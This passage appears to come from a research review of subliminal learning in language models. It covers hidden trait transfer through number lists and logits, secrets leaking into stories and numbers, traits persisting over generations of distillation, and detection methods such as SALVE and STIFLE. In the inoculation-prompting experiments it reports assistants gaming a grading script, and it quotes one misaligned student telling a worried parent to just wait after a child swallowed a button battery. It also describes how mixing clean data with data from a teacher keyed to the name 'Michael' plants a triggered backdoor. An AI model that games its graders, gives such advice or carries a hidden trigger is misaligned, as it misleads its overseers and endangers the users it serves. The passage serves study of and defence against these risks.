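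It is harder to say whether this is subliminal learning. The masking removed tokens in Hindi script, but a teacher prevented from writing Hindi script might give more probability to Hindi words in Latin letters, or to an English phrase announcing a Hindi answer. Such clues would be visible in the probabilities but not in the training text. The student and teacher also came from the same family in every test, because the method required them to divide text into the same tokens.

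Tang and colleagues found transfer across a wider range of models. Their teachers learned to prefer bears from specially written documents, and their students continued passages of ordinary text from which the researchers had screened out bears and related words. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia with an OLMo model and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student learned more from the different model than from a teacher with its own base model. With number lists, however, a shared base model usually helps a lot.

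A likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities can directly reveal the trait even when its text does not. After "in the forest there was a", for example, a bear-loving teacher can give "bear" a higher probability, and the student learns from this even if the teacher wrote "house". To test this, Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and then removed the names of ten animals from the comparison. Transfer between models with the same base fell sharply but did not disappear. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

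Much of the transfer between different models in this experiment therefore came from the trait's name, which any model with a similar vocabulary can recognise. Some transfer still occurred without animal names, mainly between models with the same base. This is closer to subliminal learning, although related words may have remained among the teacher's probabilities.

The strength of a teacher's preference does not reliably predict how much of it the teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on two sets of documents that differed only in where statements about loving bears appeared. Both sets produced about equally strong preferences for bears, but teachers trained with the statements at the start of each document passed on much less of the preference than those trained with them at the end. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's own preference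 but reduced transfer. Testing a teacher's behaviour before distillation could therefore give a misleading estimate of the risk.

### From numbers to images

In November 2026, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reported that training on numbers can change the pictures an image generator produces. The students were copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, which also serves as the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image. The encoder turns a written description into activations, and a separate network uses them to produce the picture. The researchers trained each student on 100,000 number lists, then substituted it for the original encoder and left the rest of the generator unchanged.

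Pictures of the teacher's favourite animal became more common when the description left the choice of animal open. Owl students increased the share of pictures showing owls by 7.9 percentage points for the description "A creature of the night." With "My favorite animal." as the description, cat students increased the share of cats by 5.7 points but not the share of lions, while lion students increased the share of lions by 4.7 points and hardly changed the share of cats. A general effect of training on numbers is therefore unlikely to explain the increases.

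Like the students' written answers about cats, the pictures reflected the topic of the system prompt more than its attitude. Students of cat-hating teachers also produced more cats, by 7.8 points when the description asked for a loved animal and 15.1 points when it asked for a hated one. The increases were larger for students of cat-loving teachers, at 16.5 and 25.2 points. The results don't suggest that the students of cat-hating teachers had learned to treat cats specifically as hated animals.

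Preferences for colours and art styles had almost no effect on the pictures, even though they had changed the students' representations of images and the researchers could read the colours from the students' weights. To find out why, they measured how the encoder's activations change when a description names a trait, for instance "A crimson dress." instead of "A dress." They then added this change to descriptions that did not name the trait. Spreading the change evenly over every token produced the right animal but little of the colour. Adding it only at the word "dress" did produce the colour. The small, constant shift that a student learns from numbers can therefore influence a choice that depends on the whole description, but not one that depends mainly on a single word.

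The students also interpreted ambiguous pictures differently. The researchers showed them series of images in which an animal or colour gradually became clearer, such as a photograph of a cat fading into one of an owl. In 26 of 30 cases, a student recognised its own trait earlier than students with other traits.

These experiments show transfer from text to images, but not between independently trained models, because the teacher, the student and the generator's original encoder all shared a base model. The researchers tested image generation only with Qwen-Image, but students made from Molmo2, a different model that processes images and text, also represented unrelated images as more like their teacher's favourite animal or colour.

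The effect on pictures did not depend on LoRA. The share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 points for two cat students trained with full fine-tuning and by 9.9 points for LoRA students on matching samples, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

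## Information that leaks through outputs without any training

A model can also pick up hidden information from another model's text just by reading it. Such leaks matter because AI assistants often have passwords, health records or private messages in their prompts while they write text that other people will see.

### How a prompt colours unrelated text

A model's writing tends to drift towards whatever is in its prompt, even when nobody has mentioned secrecy. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) called this semantic leakage. When they told GPT-4o that a man liked koalas and asked it to complete a sentence about his favourite food, it answered "eucalyptus leaves". They tested 13 models with 109 prompts, each containing a concept such as koalas, and compared the completions with ones generated after removing the concept. The completion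 from the full prompt was closer in meaning to the concept in 61 to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Without leakage, this would happen about half the time.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) found that the influence persists when the prompt says that Henry likes koalas and then asks about Michael's favourite food, which suggests that the koala answer is more than a playful guess about one man's tastes.

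### The secret-word experiment

Holtzman and West used secret-word stories to test whether models can prevent this leakage when instructed to. They chose 15 words, including objects such as "umbrella", abstract ideas such as "patience" and fairly neutral words such as "invoice". They put the secret word in the system prompt, and the model wrote a story of five to eight paragraphs on any subject.

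To measure leakage, the researchers used a two-way discrimination test, which psychologists developed to study faint sights and sounds. A second model, normally another copy of the model that wrote the stories, reads two stories with different secrets, receives one of the secret words, and chooses the story that goes with it. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test measures whether one story fits the word even slightly better than the other, not whether a reader would notice anything odd about a single story or could name the word unaided.

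Some models favour the story in one position. When the researchers tested only one order, DeepSeek chose the first story 76% of the time. They therefore showed every pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first story would score exactly 50%.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices under two instructions. The last column shows how often the reader named the exact word within 20 guesses when the writer had only been told not to reveal it.

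| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

Some stories made the word easy to guess. When it was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. The reader named the word on its first guess.

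The instruction not to reveal the word helped most models hide it. Without the instruction, readers correctly matched word and story 97 to 100% of the time for Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. With it, their accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and to below chance for GPT-5.4. For Opus, accuracy was 78% with or without the instruction.

These percentages are less certain than they would be if each model's 420 trials were independent. The trials covered the 105 possible pairs of 15 words, with each pair tested four times. The results therefore seem to rest on only 15 stories per model, and one unusually revealing story would affect many trials. Holtzman and West partly address this by repeating the experiment with 15 other nouns, drawn at random from a frequency list. Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet then scored between 60% and 70%, which is lower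 but still above chance.

GPT-5.4's score stayed below chance with every set of words. A score reliably below 50% also shows leakage, because it means the reader is responding to something in the stories but misinterpreting it. The evidence is weaker for Gemini, whose score of 44.6% could more easily have come from a few stories by chance.

### Why hiding the word also gives it away

When the researchers told models to avoid every theme and image associated with the word, scores fell well below 50% for all the models except DeepSeek. With "patience" as its secret, Opus wrote about a furious man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. The story paired with it had a different secret and was not written to avoid patience, so it looked like the better match and the reader chose it.

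A reader who knows about this habit can reverse their answers. This turns GPT-5.4's 8.8% into 91.2%, so the model that seemed to hide its word best becomes the easiest to read. But the reader has to know which instruction the writer received, because reversing the answers for ordinary secret-keeping would make most of them wrong. Telling the reader to look for conspicuous gaps worked less well. It raised the score for Opus's stories to 59.5%, but the scores for stories by Llama, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 stayed below chance.

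Avoidance can also show up across a set of stories. Sonnet set at least ten of its 15 "hiding" stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was. But the story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room, so someone who read the whole set could have found the word by elimination.

Actively hiding the word did protect it from readers who had no candidate words. Across all the models, readers named the exact word in 2 of 210 attempts, compared with 45 of 210 when the writers had only been told not to reveal it.

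Holtzman and West suggest that a model must attend to a word to avoid it, and that this attention affects its other choices. They found some support for this by giving writers a second word, a decoy, to focus on instead. With Llama, the score for the real secret fell to 51%, while readers identified the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy worked less well for Opus and DeepSeek and did not help Sonnet.

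### When nothing leaks

Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret, with scores between 46% and 55% for the five models tested, because the models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Opus told one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and for the other four it told the same joke as when it had no secret.

Length alone doesn't explain the difference. Jokes with several paragraphs of build-up leaked in DeepSeek and Sonnet, at 70% and 72%, but five-paragraph essays stayed close to chance in every model except Llama. Stories may leak more because the writer has to choose a setting, characters and a plot, and the secret can sway any choice between options that are otherwise about equally likely.

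Small models also scored close to chance. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion weights to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Larger models may leak more because they follow their system prompts more closely and write more varied stories. But models in this study normally read their own stories, so the small ones may have scored lower because they were worse at detecting the leaked information.

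### How much information a story carries

An accuracy can be converted into bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the secret is equally likely to be either of two words, and the reader is right with probability p whichever word it is, the reader's answer provides

information = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after the reader has answered. At 50% accuracy it is a full bit, so the answer provides no information. At 79% it is about 0.74 bits, so each story reveals roughly 0.26 bits of information.

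Small leaks can add up over several outputs. If a writer kept the same secret through three stories and the reader's errors were independent, the majority of the reader's three answers would be right about 89% of the time. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because the same misleading association could lead the reader to a wrong answer every time.

The estimate of 0.26 bits simplifies the experiment. It applies to each comparison of two stories, and a reader given one story and two possible words might do worse. It also ignores that error rates varied by word. GPT-5.4 always matched "entropy" to the right story but never matched "bracket" correctly. Its overall accuracy of 42% converts to only 0.02 bits, but someone who knew which words it got wrong could learn far more from its answers.

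The formula also counts only the information a particular reader extracts from the text. DeepSeek matched its own stories to their words 77.6% of the time, which gives 0.23 bits. Opus matched the same stories 86.7% of the time, which gives 0.43 bits.

### Secret numbers and stored memories

Even an arbitrary number can leak, though it has fewer associations that could shape a story than a word such as "lighthouse". In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to protect. None of the models revealed it when asked directly. The researchers then trained a separate small model to infer the number from each model's answers to ordinary requests. In the best cases, it recovered every two-digit number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

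A random two-digit number contains 6.64 bits of information. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful reader reduced the uncertainty to 0.54 bits, which means that about 6.1 bits leaked. This is far more than the 0.26 bits leaked by a pair of stories, but the reader was trained for the task and the figure comes from the most revealing of many settings. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing about numbers with four or more digits. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most about the digits and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing, so which kind of output is risky depends on the kind of secret.

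Fairoze and colleagues think avoidance explains much of the leak. A model told to protect the number 47 will write it less often than other two-digit numbers, and over enough answers the gap becomes noticeable. When a prompt contained several numbers, the reader could recover only the one the model had been told to protect, which supports this explanation. Models that avoided their secrets more also tended to leak more, although this correlation came mainly from the difference between the leaky models and the two resistant ones.

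Stronger instructions can backfire. The reader identified about 5% of Opus's digits correctly, no better than chance, when Opus had a brief confidentiality instruction, but 64% when it had a long and emphatic policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found the opposite trend in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. Telling the model to ignore its password, or warning it of an audit, reduced leakage but did not stop it. Models may avoid a secret less when told to act as though it doesn't exist than when told to guard it. However, the two studies also used different models and different ways of reading the outputs, so the wording may not explain the different results.

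Ordinary prose can also reveal what an assistant knows about its user. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus a random selection of memories from one fictional user's profile, such as health conditions and financial events, and had it do routine writing tasks. They then trained a model to tell from the text whether a given memory had been in the prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the memories, compared with 8.2% for a judge model that looked for explicit mentions. The improvement is modest and comes from a single profile, but it suggests that looking for explicit mentions misses some of what leaks.

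### Reading compared with training

Both kinds of leak through reading differ from subliminal learning, though the leak through number lists resembles it in one important respect.

| | Reading a story for a secret word | Reading number lists for a secret number | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes | A fact about the writer's current prompt | A fact about the writer's current prompt | A disposition, such as a preference for owls |
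| Do the receiver's weights change? | No | Not when the writer's own model does the reading | Yes |
| Can a different model receive it? | Yes, sometimes better than the writer | Much less well, unless trained to | Usually weakly or not at all |
| Could a person detect it? | Often, probably | Probably not | Probably not |

A secret in a prompt affects what the model writes only while that prompt is present, whereas a trait acquired through training can reappear in later conversations. Nief and colleagues found, however, that such a trait may largely disappear without the system prompt used in training.

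In the secret-word experiment, the reader was told that there was a secret and given a specific question to answer, while a student in subliminal learning is not told to look for anything.

Different models can pick up information that leaks into a story because it leaks through associations they share, such as the one between a lighthouse and a lens at the top of a spiral staircase. This kind of leakage is the counterpart of subtle generalisation in training. Leakage through number lists is closer to subliminal learning, because much of the signal seems to depend on the probabilities of the model that wrote the lists. Bhardwaj and colleagues could detect a password in Qwen's random numbers even after removing every list that contained the password or a close variant, but two models from other families were much worse at detecting it in the same lists.

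Nobody has formally tested whether people can match the stories to their secrets, though Holtzman and West write that they could informally recognise stories with a secret. The evidence is better for semantic leakage without secrecy. Gonen and colleagues asked two people who did not know the study's purpose which of two completions was closer in meaning to a given word. Their judgements gave a leakage rate of 66.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where 50% would mean no leakage. By contrast, Feng and colleagues describe the training data in covert transfer as showing little or no trace of the trait to a human reader or a judge model.

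Text in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Zur and colleagues showed that putting a favourite number in the prompt changed a model's favourite animal. *Thought Virus* reports that a bias introduced this way can spread through a network of six AI agents, growing weaker as it passes between them. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) and *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) report that agents that interact repeatedly can also develop private meanings for ordinary messages.

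## What happens when data are mixed and when students become teachers

Most experiments on covert transfer train one student only on one teacher's output, then stop. Developers may also use that student to write training data for the next model, and they combine data from many sources. Either practice could weaken a hidden trait until it no longer matters, or let small effects build up. In June 2026, *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* still listed accumulation over successive rounds as an open question. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) noted that researchers had studied model collapse, the loss of quality when models repeatedly train on model-written text, over many generations, but subliminal learning over only one.

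### Ten generations of number lists

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher, on 90 questions and answers praising owls. The teacher then continued 30,000 short number sequences, and a filter kept only replies made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those replies to become generation one, which wrote the numbers for generation two, and so on. Only the teacher trained on text about owls. The researchers ran three of these chains, which they call lineages, using rank-16 LoRA.

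They tested every generation on 20 questions that call for a choice of animal, such as which species to follow on a live nature camera, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. On the same questions, they also measured how far training had shifted the model's activations in the owl direction:

shift = v · (h_student − h_base)

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and v is a unit vector in the direction that owl training moved the teachers of the other two lineages. Leaving out the lineage's own teacher keeps that teacher's quirks from counting as part of the trait.

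| Generation | Answers mentioning an owl | Internal shift, relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | about 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, so the trait clearly survived ten rounds. The largest loss came in the first round, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers. After that, the internal shift fell roughly in proportion to k^(−0.11), where k is the generation, so doubling the length of the chain reduces the shift by about 7%. If this trend continued, the shift at generation 100 would still be 45% of the teacher's. But ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears or settles at some level.

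These three lineages also had a favourable start. The researchers trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight always named the owl, but the share of their replies that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because their teachers had high pass rates. The teacher with the lowest rate produced only 444 usable lists, and its students did not acquire the preference. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 lists, its student's owl rate fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, close to the original model's 2.5% on those questions. A trait could therefore be lost in the first round because too few examples pass the filter.

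Every generation in the chain also started from the same base model, whereas a developer's successive models may differ in size or design. Tang and colleagues had Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights teach each other through number lists. Only 18% of students beat every control student, and the median gain among those was 1.9 percentage points. A chain that moved between different base models would probably lose the trait much faster.

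### Present but not expressed

When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt during testing, none of the 180 answers from generation-ten students mentioned an owl. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75 to 87% of their answers, so the questions could still reveal the preference. The students' internal shift remained positive on all 20 questions, but was about 30% as large as with the prompt. This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that a student's trait becomes tied to the system prompt used in training.

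However, a positive shift is weak evidence of the trait. Students in the failed lineage had a shift of about the same size when tested with the default prompt, although they had never acquired the preference.

The researchers therefore tested whether the change inside the students could produce the behaviour. They measured how a generation-ten student's activations differed from the original model's with the default prompt, then added this difference to the original model as a steering vector. With the vector added, the original model mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% without it, averaged over the three lineages. Vectors from the failed lineage and from a lineage with no owl training never had this effect.

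The students had therefore learned a direction that can produce owl answers even without the prompt. But these rates required a vector 93% as large as the typical activation at that layer, and the vector came from students that had the prompt. The experiment does not show that the much smaller shift that remains without the prompt has any effect. The simplest explanation is that removing the prompt makes the shift too small to change an answer. All the students in these lineages wrote their numbers with the default prompt in place, so it is also unknown whether a student that never expresses a trait could pass it on.

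### Traits that anyone can see

There is more evidence about repeated training on text that displays a trait openly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They trained each new generation from the original model, using the previous generation's answers to requests for advice. The traits usually faded or held steady, and with enough data one trait lasted at least 20 generations without growing stronger.

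In a version that used free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When it did grow, the model usually became less coherent, and one superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

Traits grew reliably only when models were trained with direct preference optimisation and each generation continued from the previous generation's weights. Training favoured the previous generation's answers over the original model's, so it kept pushing the trait in the same direction. Restarting from the original model each time mostly stopped the growth. Vo and colleagues always restarted, so the slow decay they found may not apply to a developer who keeps updating one model.

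### When clean data strengthen a hidden effect

Mixing in unaffected data usually weakens transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* replaced part of a dataset of 10,000 number lists with random numbers or numbers from an unbiased teacher, and the student's preference weakened as the share of biased lists fell. Schrodi and colleagues found that taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated transfer.

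In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, reported an exception in *Homeopathic Learning*. They found that affected data that do little on their own can produce a strong hidden behaviour once clean data are added. The name comes from homeopathy's claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the subliminal version, the researchers told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German and had it write number lists for prompts in which the user was called Michael. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then asked the students ordinary questions in English and counted the German answers.

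| Student's training data | German answers to "Michael" |
|---|---|
| 5,000 affected lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000 lists, for as many steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 affected lists | at most 4% |
| 5,000 affected lists and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The student trained on the mixture never answered in German when the prompt had another name or no name. It had learned a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The same happened with a preference for owls. Training on 10,000 affected lists alone raised the owl rate for Michael by 0.4 percentage points relative to other names. When 100,000 clean lists were added, the increase was 49.8 points.

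The effect occurs only when the affected data contain a feature that the clean data lack. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tested, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%. The clean data also have to resemble the affected data. The German rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, but replacing half of them only weakened the effect.

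Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with misalignment. They used inoculation prompting, in which a developer adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to the training examples that contain it. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the request and behave well otherwise. In the examples with bad behaviour, the prompt set passing a grading script as the only goal, and the assistant gamed the grading, for instance by defining a term with a string of keywords. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

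Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were affected, 6.7% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When only 20% were affected, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. In one misaligned answer, the student told a user to just wait after the user worried that a four-year-old had swallowed a button battery. The researchers reported each student's rate at its worst point in training, which inflates the rates slightly, but students trained only on clean examples reached just 5.4% by this measure.

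The affected examples show the gaming openly, so this is not subliminal learning. The researchers also ran a subliminal version with a teacher that was misaligned only when the user was called Michael. Students trained on 300,000 number lists that the teacher wrote for Michael gave him misaligned answers 13.5% of the time. The rate was 74.6% when the training set was the same size but also included lists the teacher wrote for other users. The effect was weak with training sets of about 30,000 lists and did not appear in every run.

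### How contrasting data shift the credit

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. In the affected lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data do not show which one goes with the German trait. The student can link the trait to either, and training favours the link that needs the smaller change. The researchers assume that this is the link to the task, because a request for numbers and a list in reply affect the model much more than a single name does. Ordinary conversations contain no number task, so a trait linked to the task does not appear there. When clean lists are added, the task also occurs without the trait. Linking the trait to the task then produces errors, so the student links it to the name instead.

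Let θ be the full strength of the trait, and let b_task and b_name be the parts that the student credits to the task and to the name. Leaving out random noise, the student minimises

n_p(θ − b_task − b_name)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_name²

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of affected and clean examples. The value q measures how closely the clean task matches the affected one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c set the cost of crediting the task and the name, and a is much smaller than c. At the minimum,

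(a + q·n_c)·b_task = c·b_name = n_p(θ − b_task − b_name)

Solving for the share of the trait credited to the name gives

L = b_name / θ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 affected lists alone gives L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists reduces the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 0.76. Increasing the affected lists to 100,000 without adding clean ones barely changes L, because the last term stays at 30. Adding unrelated clean data does not raise L either, because q is then zero.

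The formula also implies that a minimum amount of affected data is necessary. With 400 affected lists, c/n_p is 3.75, so L cannot exceed 0.21 however many clean lists the developer adds. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen gave some German answers after training on 500 affected lists but none after training on 400. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) also reports a threshold, with a sudden rise in flattery at around 250 affected examples.

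An image classifier shows the shift in credit more directly. The researchers trained it on digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and were all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The classifier then called 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 a 7 when they had no patch, but only 9.8% of the other digits when they had one, so it had linked the label 7 to the kind of digit rather than to the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the share of other digits with the patch that it called a 7 to 60.5%.

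Activations in two of the German students also fit the explanation. One student had trained on 100,000 affected lists alone and never answered in German, but its activations still moved slightly towards German for every name, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for the others. The owl students without their system prompt also had a small internal shift that did not show in their answers. The other German student had trained on the mixture, and its activations moved by 600 units for Michael, while their shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction.

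The regression model does not explain some results. It predicts that affected data alone will never be enough, but Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor from 50,000 affected lists without any clean data. The regression model also does not include training in batches. With 500 affected lists, adding more clean data reduced the German rate once the average batch contained less than one affected list.

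### Checking datasets one at a time

A developer might test a new dataset by training a small model on it and looking for changes in behaviour. The 5,000 German lists and the clean lists would each pass this test, but together they create a backdoor. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would reveal the backdoor only if some test prompts contained the trigger.

The trigger could also arise by accident. A developer might distil several specialised models into one when only one of these teachers has an unwanted trait. If that teacher's outputs all concern one subject or follow one template, that subject or template could act as the trigger, with the other teachers' outputs as the clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal which teacher produced each output before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

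How often this would happen in practice is uncertain. The language experiments used two models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and the researchers constructed the affected data themselves. Most of the experiments used the trigger "Michael", and almost all used LoRA. When the researchers fully fine-tuned Gemma, it learned the German backdoor in all nine runs but lost it in six. Training on a dataset of risky financial advice alone made students misaligned. Adding a trigger and clean data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, where it stayed the same or became only slightly stronger.

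No experiment has yet combined mixed data with repeated generations of students becoming teachers. Vo and colleagues point out that real training data form a network, in which a model may learn from several others that share an ancestor. A trait that reached the model by several routes might fade below the level needed for transfer, or the routes together might strengthen it.

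## Detecting and removing a transferred trait

A developer who buys a dataset or takes over a model that someone else trained usually doesn't know whether it carries a hidden trait, or which trait to look for. Some detection methods inspect the training data, and others inspect the weights of a model trained on that data. Other methods change the training so that the model picks up less of the trait, but several of these work only if the developer already knows what the trait is.

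### Why filters miss the signal

A content filter can catch only what has a recognisable connection to the trait. For example, in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for lions continued lists of human names. GPT-4.1 scored each list, and the researchers kept only those it gave less than a one-in-100-million chance of referring to lions. This reduced the number of lists from 24,857 to 5,590, and the names rejected most often included Lionel, Leo and Leon. The researchers trained students on name lists filtered this way for nine animals, and the preference still transferred strongly for all nine.

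Lists of numbers contain nothing like "Leo", so a judge that reads one list at a time has no grounds for rejecting any of them.

Examining a model's internals as it processes the data doesn't necessarily reveal a transferred trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compared a model's average activations on 512 lists from a teacher biased toward an animal with those on 512 control lists, and did the same with gradients. For prompted teachers, neither comparison showed a useful trace of the animal. Blank and colleagues did find a slight alignment between such gradients and the teacher's steering vector, but they already had that vector for comparison.

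### Recovering the teacher's prompt from the data

In September 2026, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduced SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which searches for a system prompt that would explain a dataset. It relies on the fact that a prompted teacher and the base model have the same weights. Let s* be the teacher's system prompt, x a request and y the teacher's reply. If the base model has some other system prompt s, its average loss on the teacher's replies is

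loss(s) = average of [ −log P(y | x, s) ] = loss(s*) + average of KL( P(· | x, s*) ‖ P(· | x, s) )

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are identical, so no prompt can have a lower loss than the teacher's own.

Suppose the next digit is always 4 or 7, and a prompt about cats raises the probability of 7 from 0.5 to 0.6. On digits from the cat-loving teacher, the average loss is 0.673 with the cat prompt and 0.693 without it. A prompt that raised the probability to 0.7 would overshoot and give a loss of 0.696. These differences are too small to detect in a few digits, but 10,000 lists contain enough digits to measure them.

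The researchers also prove that, under mild conditions, no other prompt has an equally low loss. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data sampled at temperature 1, and real datasets do not meet these assumptions. Trying every possible text is also impossible, so SALVE aims for a prompt with a similar meaning.

It begins by training a soft prompt, 128 lists of numbers that replace the system prompt's token embeddings. Because these numbers can take any value, gradient descent can adjust them to lower the loss while the model's own weights stay fixed. The trained soft prompt fits the data well, but a person cannot read it.

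SALVE then gets the same model to put the soft prompt into words. It inserts the soft prompt where the system prompt normally goes and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. This works surprisingly often, although the model sometimes returns a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant" instead.

SALVE uses a beam search to make this verbalisation more reliable. It keeps four partial prompts and, in each round, samples 16 next sentences for each. It tries each of the 64 texts as an ordinary system prompt, measures the loss on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss. After 12 rounds, it returns the text that had the lowest loss at any point.

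The researchers ran SALVE five times on Qwen2.5-7B number lists for each of four animals. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the teacher's animal. One prompt from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When they used the recovered prompts as system prompts, Qwen named the animal in 88% of answers on average, compared with 98% for the original prompts and 4% with no system prompt.

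| Source of the prompt | Loss on the number lists | Prompts naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own prompt | 0.410 | – |
| No system prompt | 0.523 | – |
| OPRO, in which GPT-5.4-mini proposes prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA, a gradient-based search over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier soft-prompt method | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| SALVE, best of many separate attempts | 0.441 | 18 of 20 |
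| SALVE with beam search | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |

Five other methods also never named the animal. GBDA's prompts were gibberish, yet they closed 63% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the teacher's prompt. A prompt can therefore imitate much of the teacher's prompt's effect on the numbers without mentioning the animal, so a low loss alone does not show that a method has found the trait. The successful methods differ from these by having the model describe a soft prompt. The beam search added little here. A SALVE run took only about 1.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

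The researchers also tried SALVE on real preference data chosen by logit-linear selection, which keeps the pairs that a trait prompt favours most. They used OLMo-2-1B to select 25,000 of about 740,000 pairs for either flattery or misalignment. They then ran SALVE with OLMo-2-1B and four unrelated models. A language model predicted five changes in behaviour from each recovered prompt, and a judge checked whether any matched the target trait.

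For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually led to a correct prediction. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never led to one. Some successful prompts were very direct, such as one that began by telling the model to imagine it was a malevolent AI. Others contained invented details, such as a flattery prompt that also mentioned a dislike of carbohydrates.

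SALVE can identify a trait without anyone having to guess it, but it needs the weights of a suitable model, and a short prompt must be able to describe the trait. It worked much less well when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, the candidate prompts included one that named the animal, but a different prompt fitted the numbers better, so a more thorough search would not have fixed the problem. When the researchers mixed unbiased lists into the biased ones, SALVE began naming the animal at about the same proportion of biased lists that students needed to begin acquiring the preference. All these datasets were built to carry a trait, and it is unclear how well SALVE would find an accidental one among the other patterns in a commercial dataset.

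### Comparing several weight updates

In October 2026, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* introduced STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), which also works when the trait is unknown. It requires several datasets on different tasks, all from the same teacher. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset and records the weight update Δ_j, the trained weights minus the starting weights. If the teacher's preference for owls affects all its outputs, that preference should contribute about equally to every update, while the skills that the datasets teach should contribute more to some updates than to others.

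STIFLE makes three assumptions:

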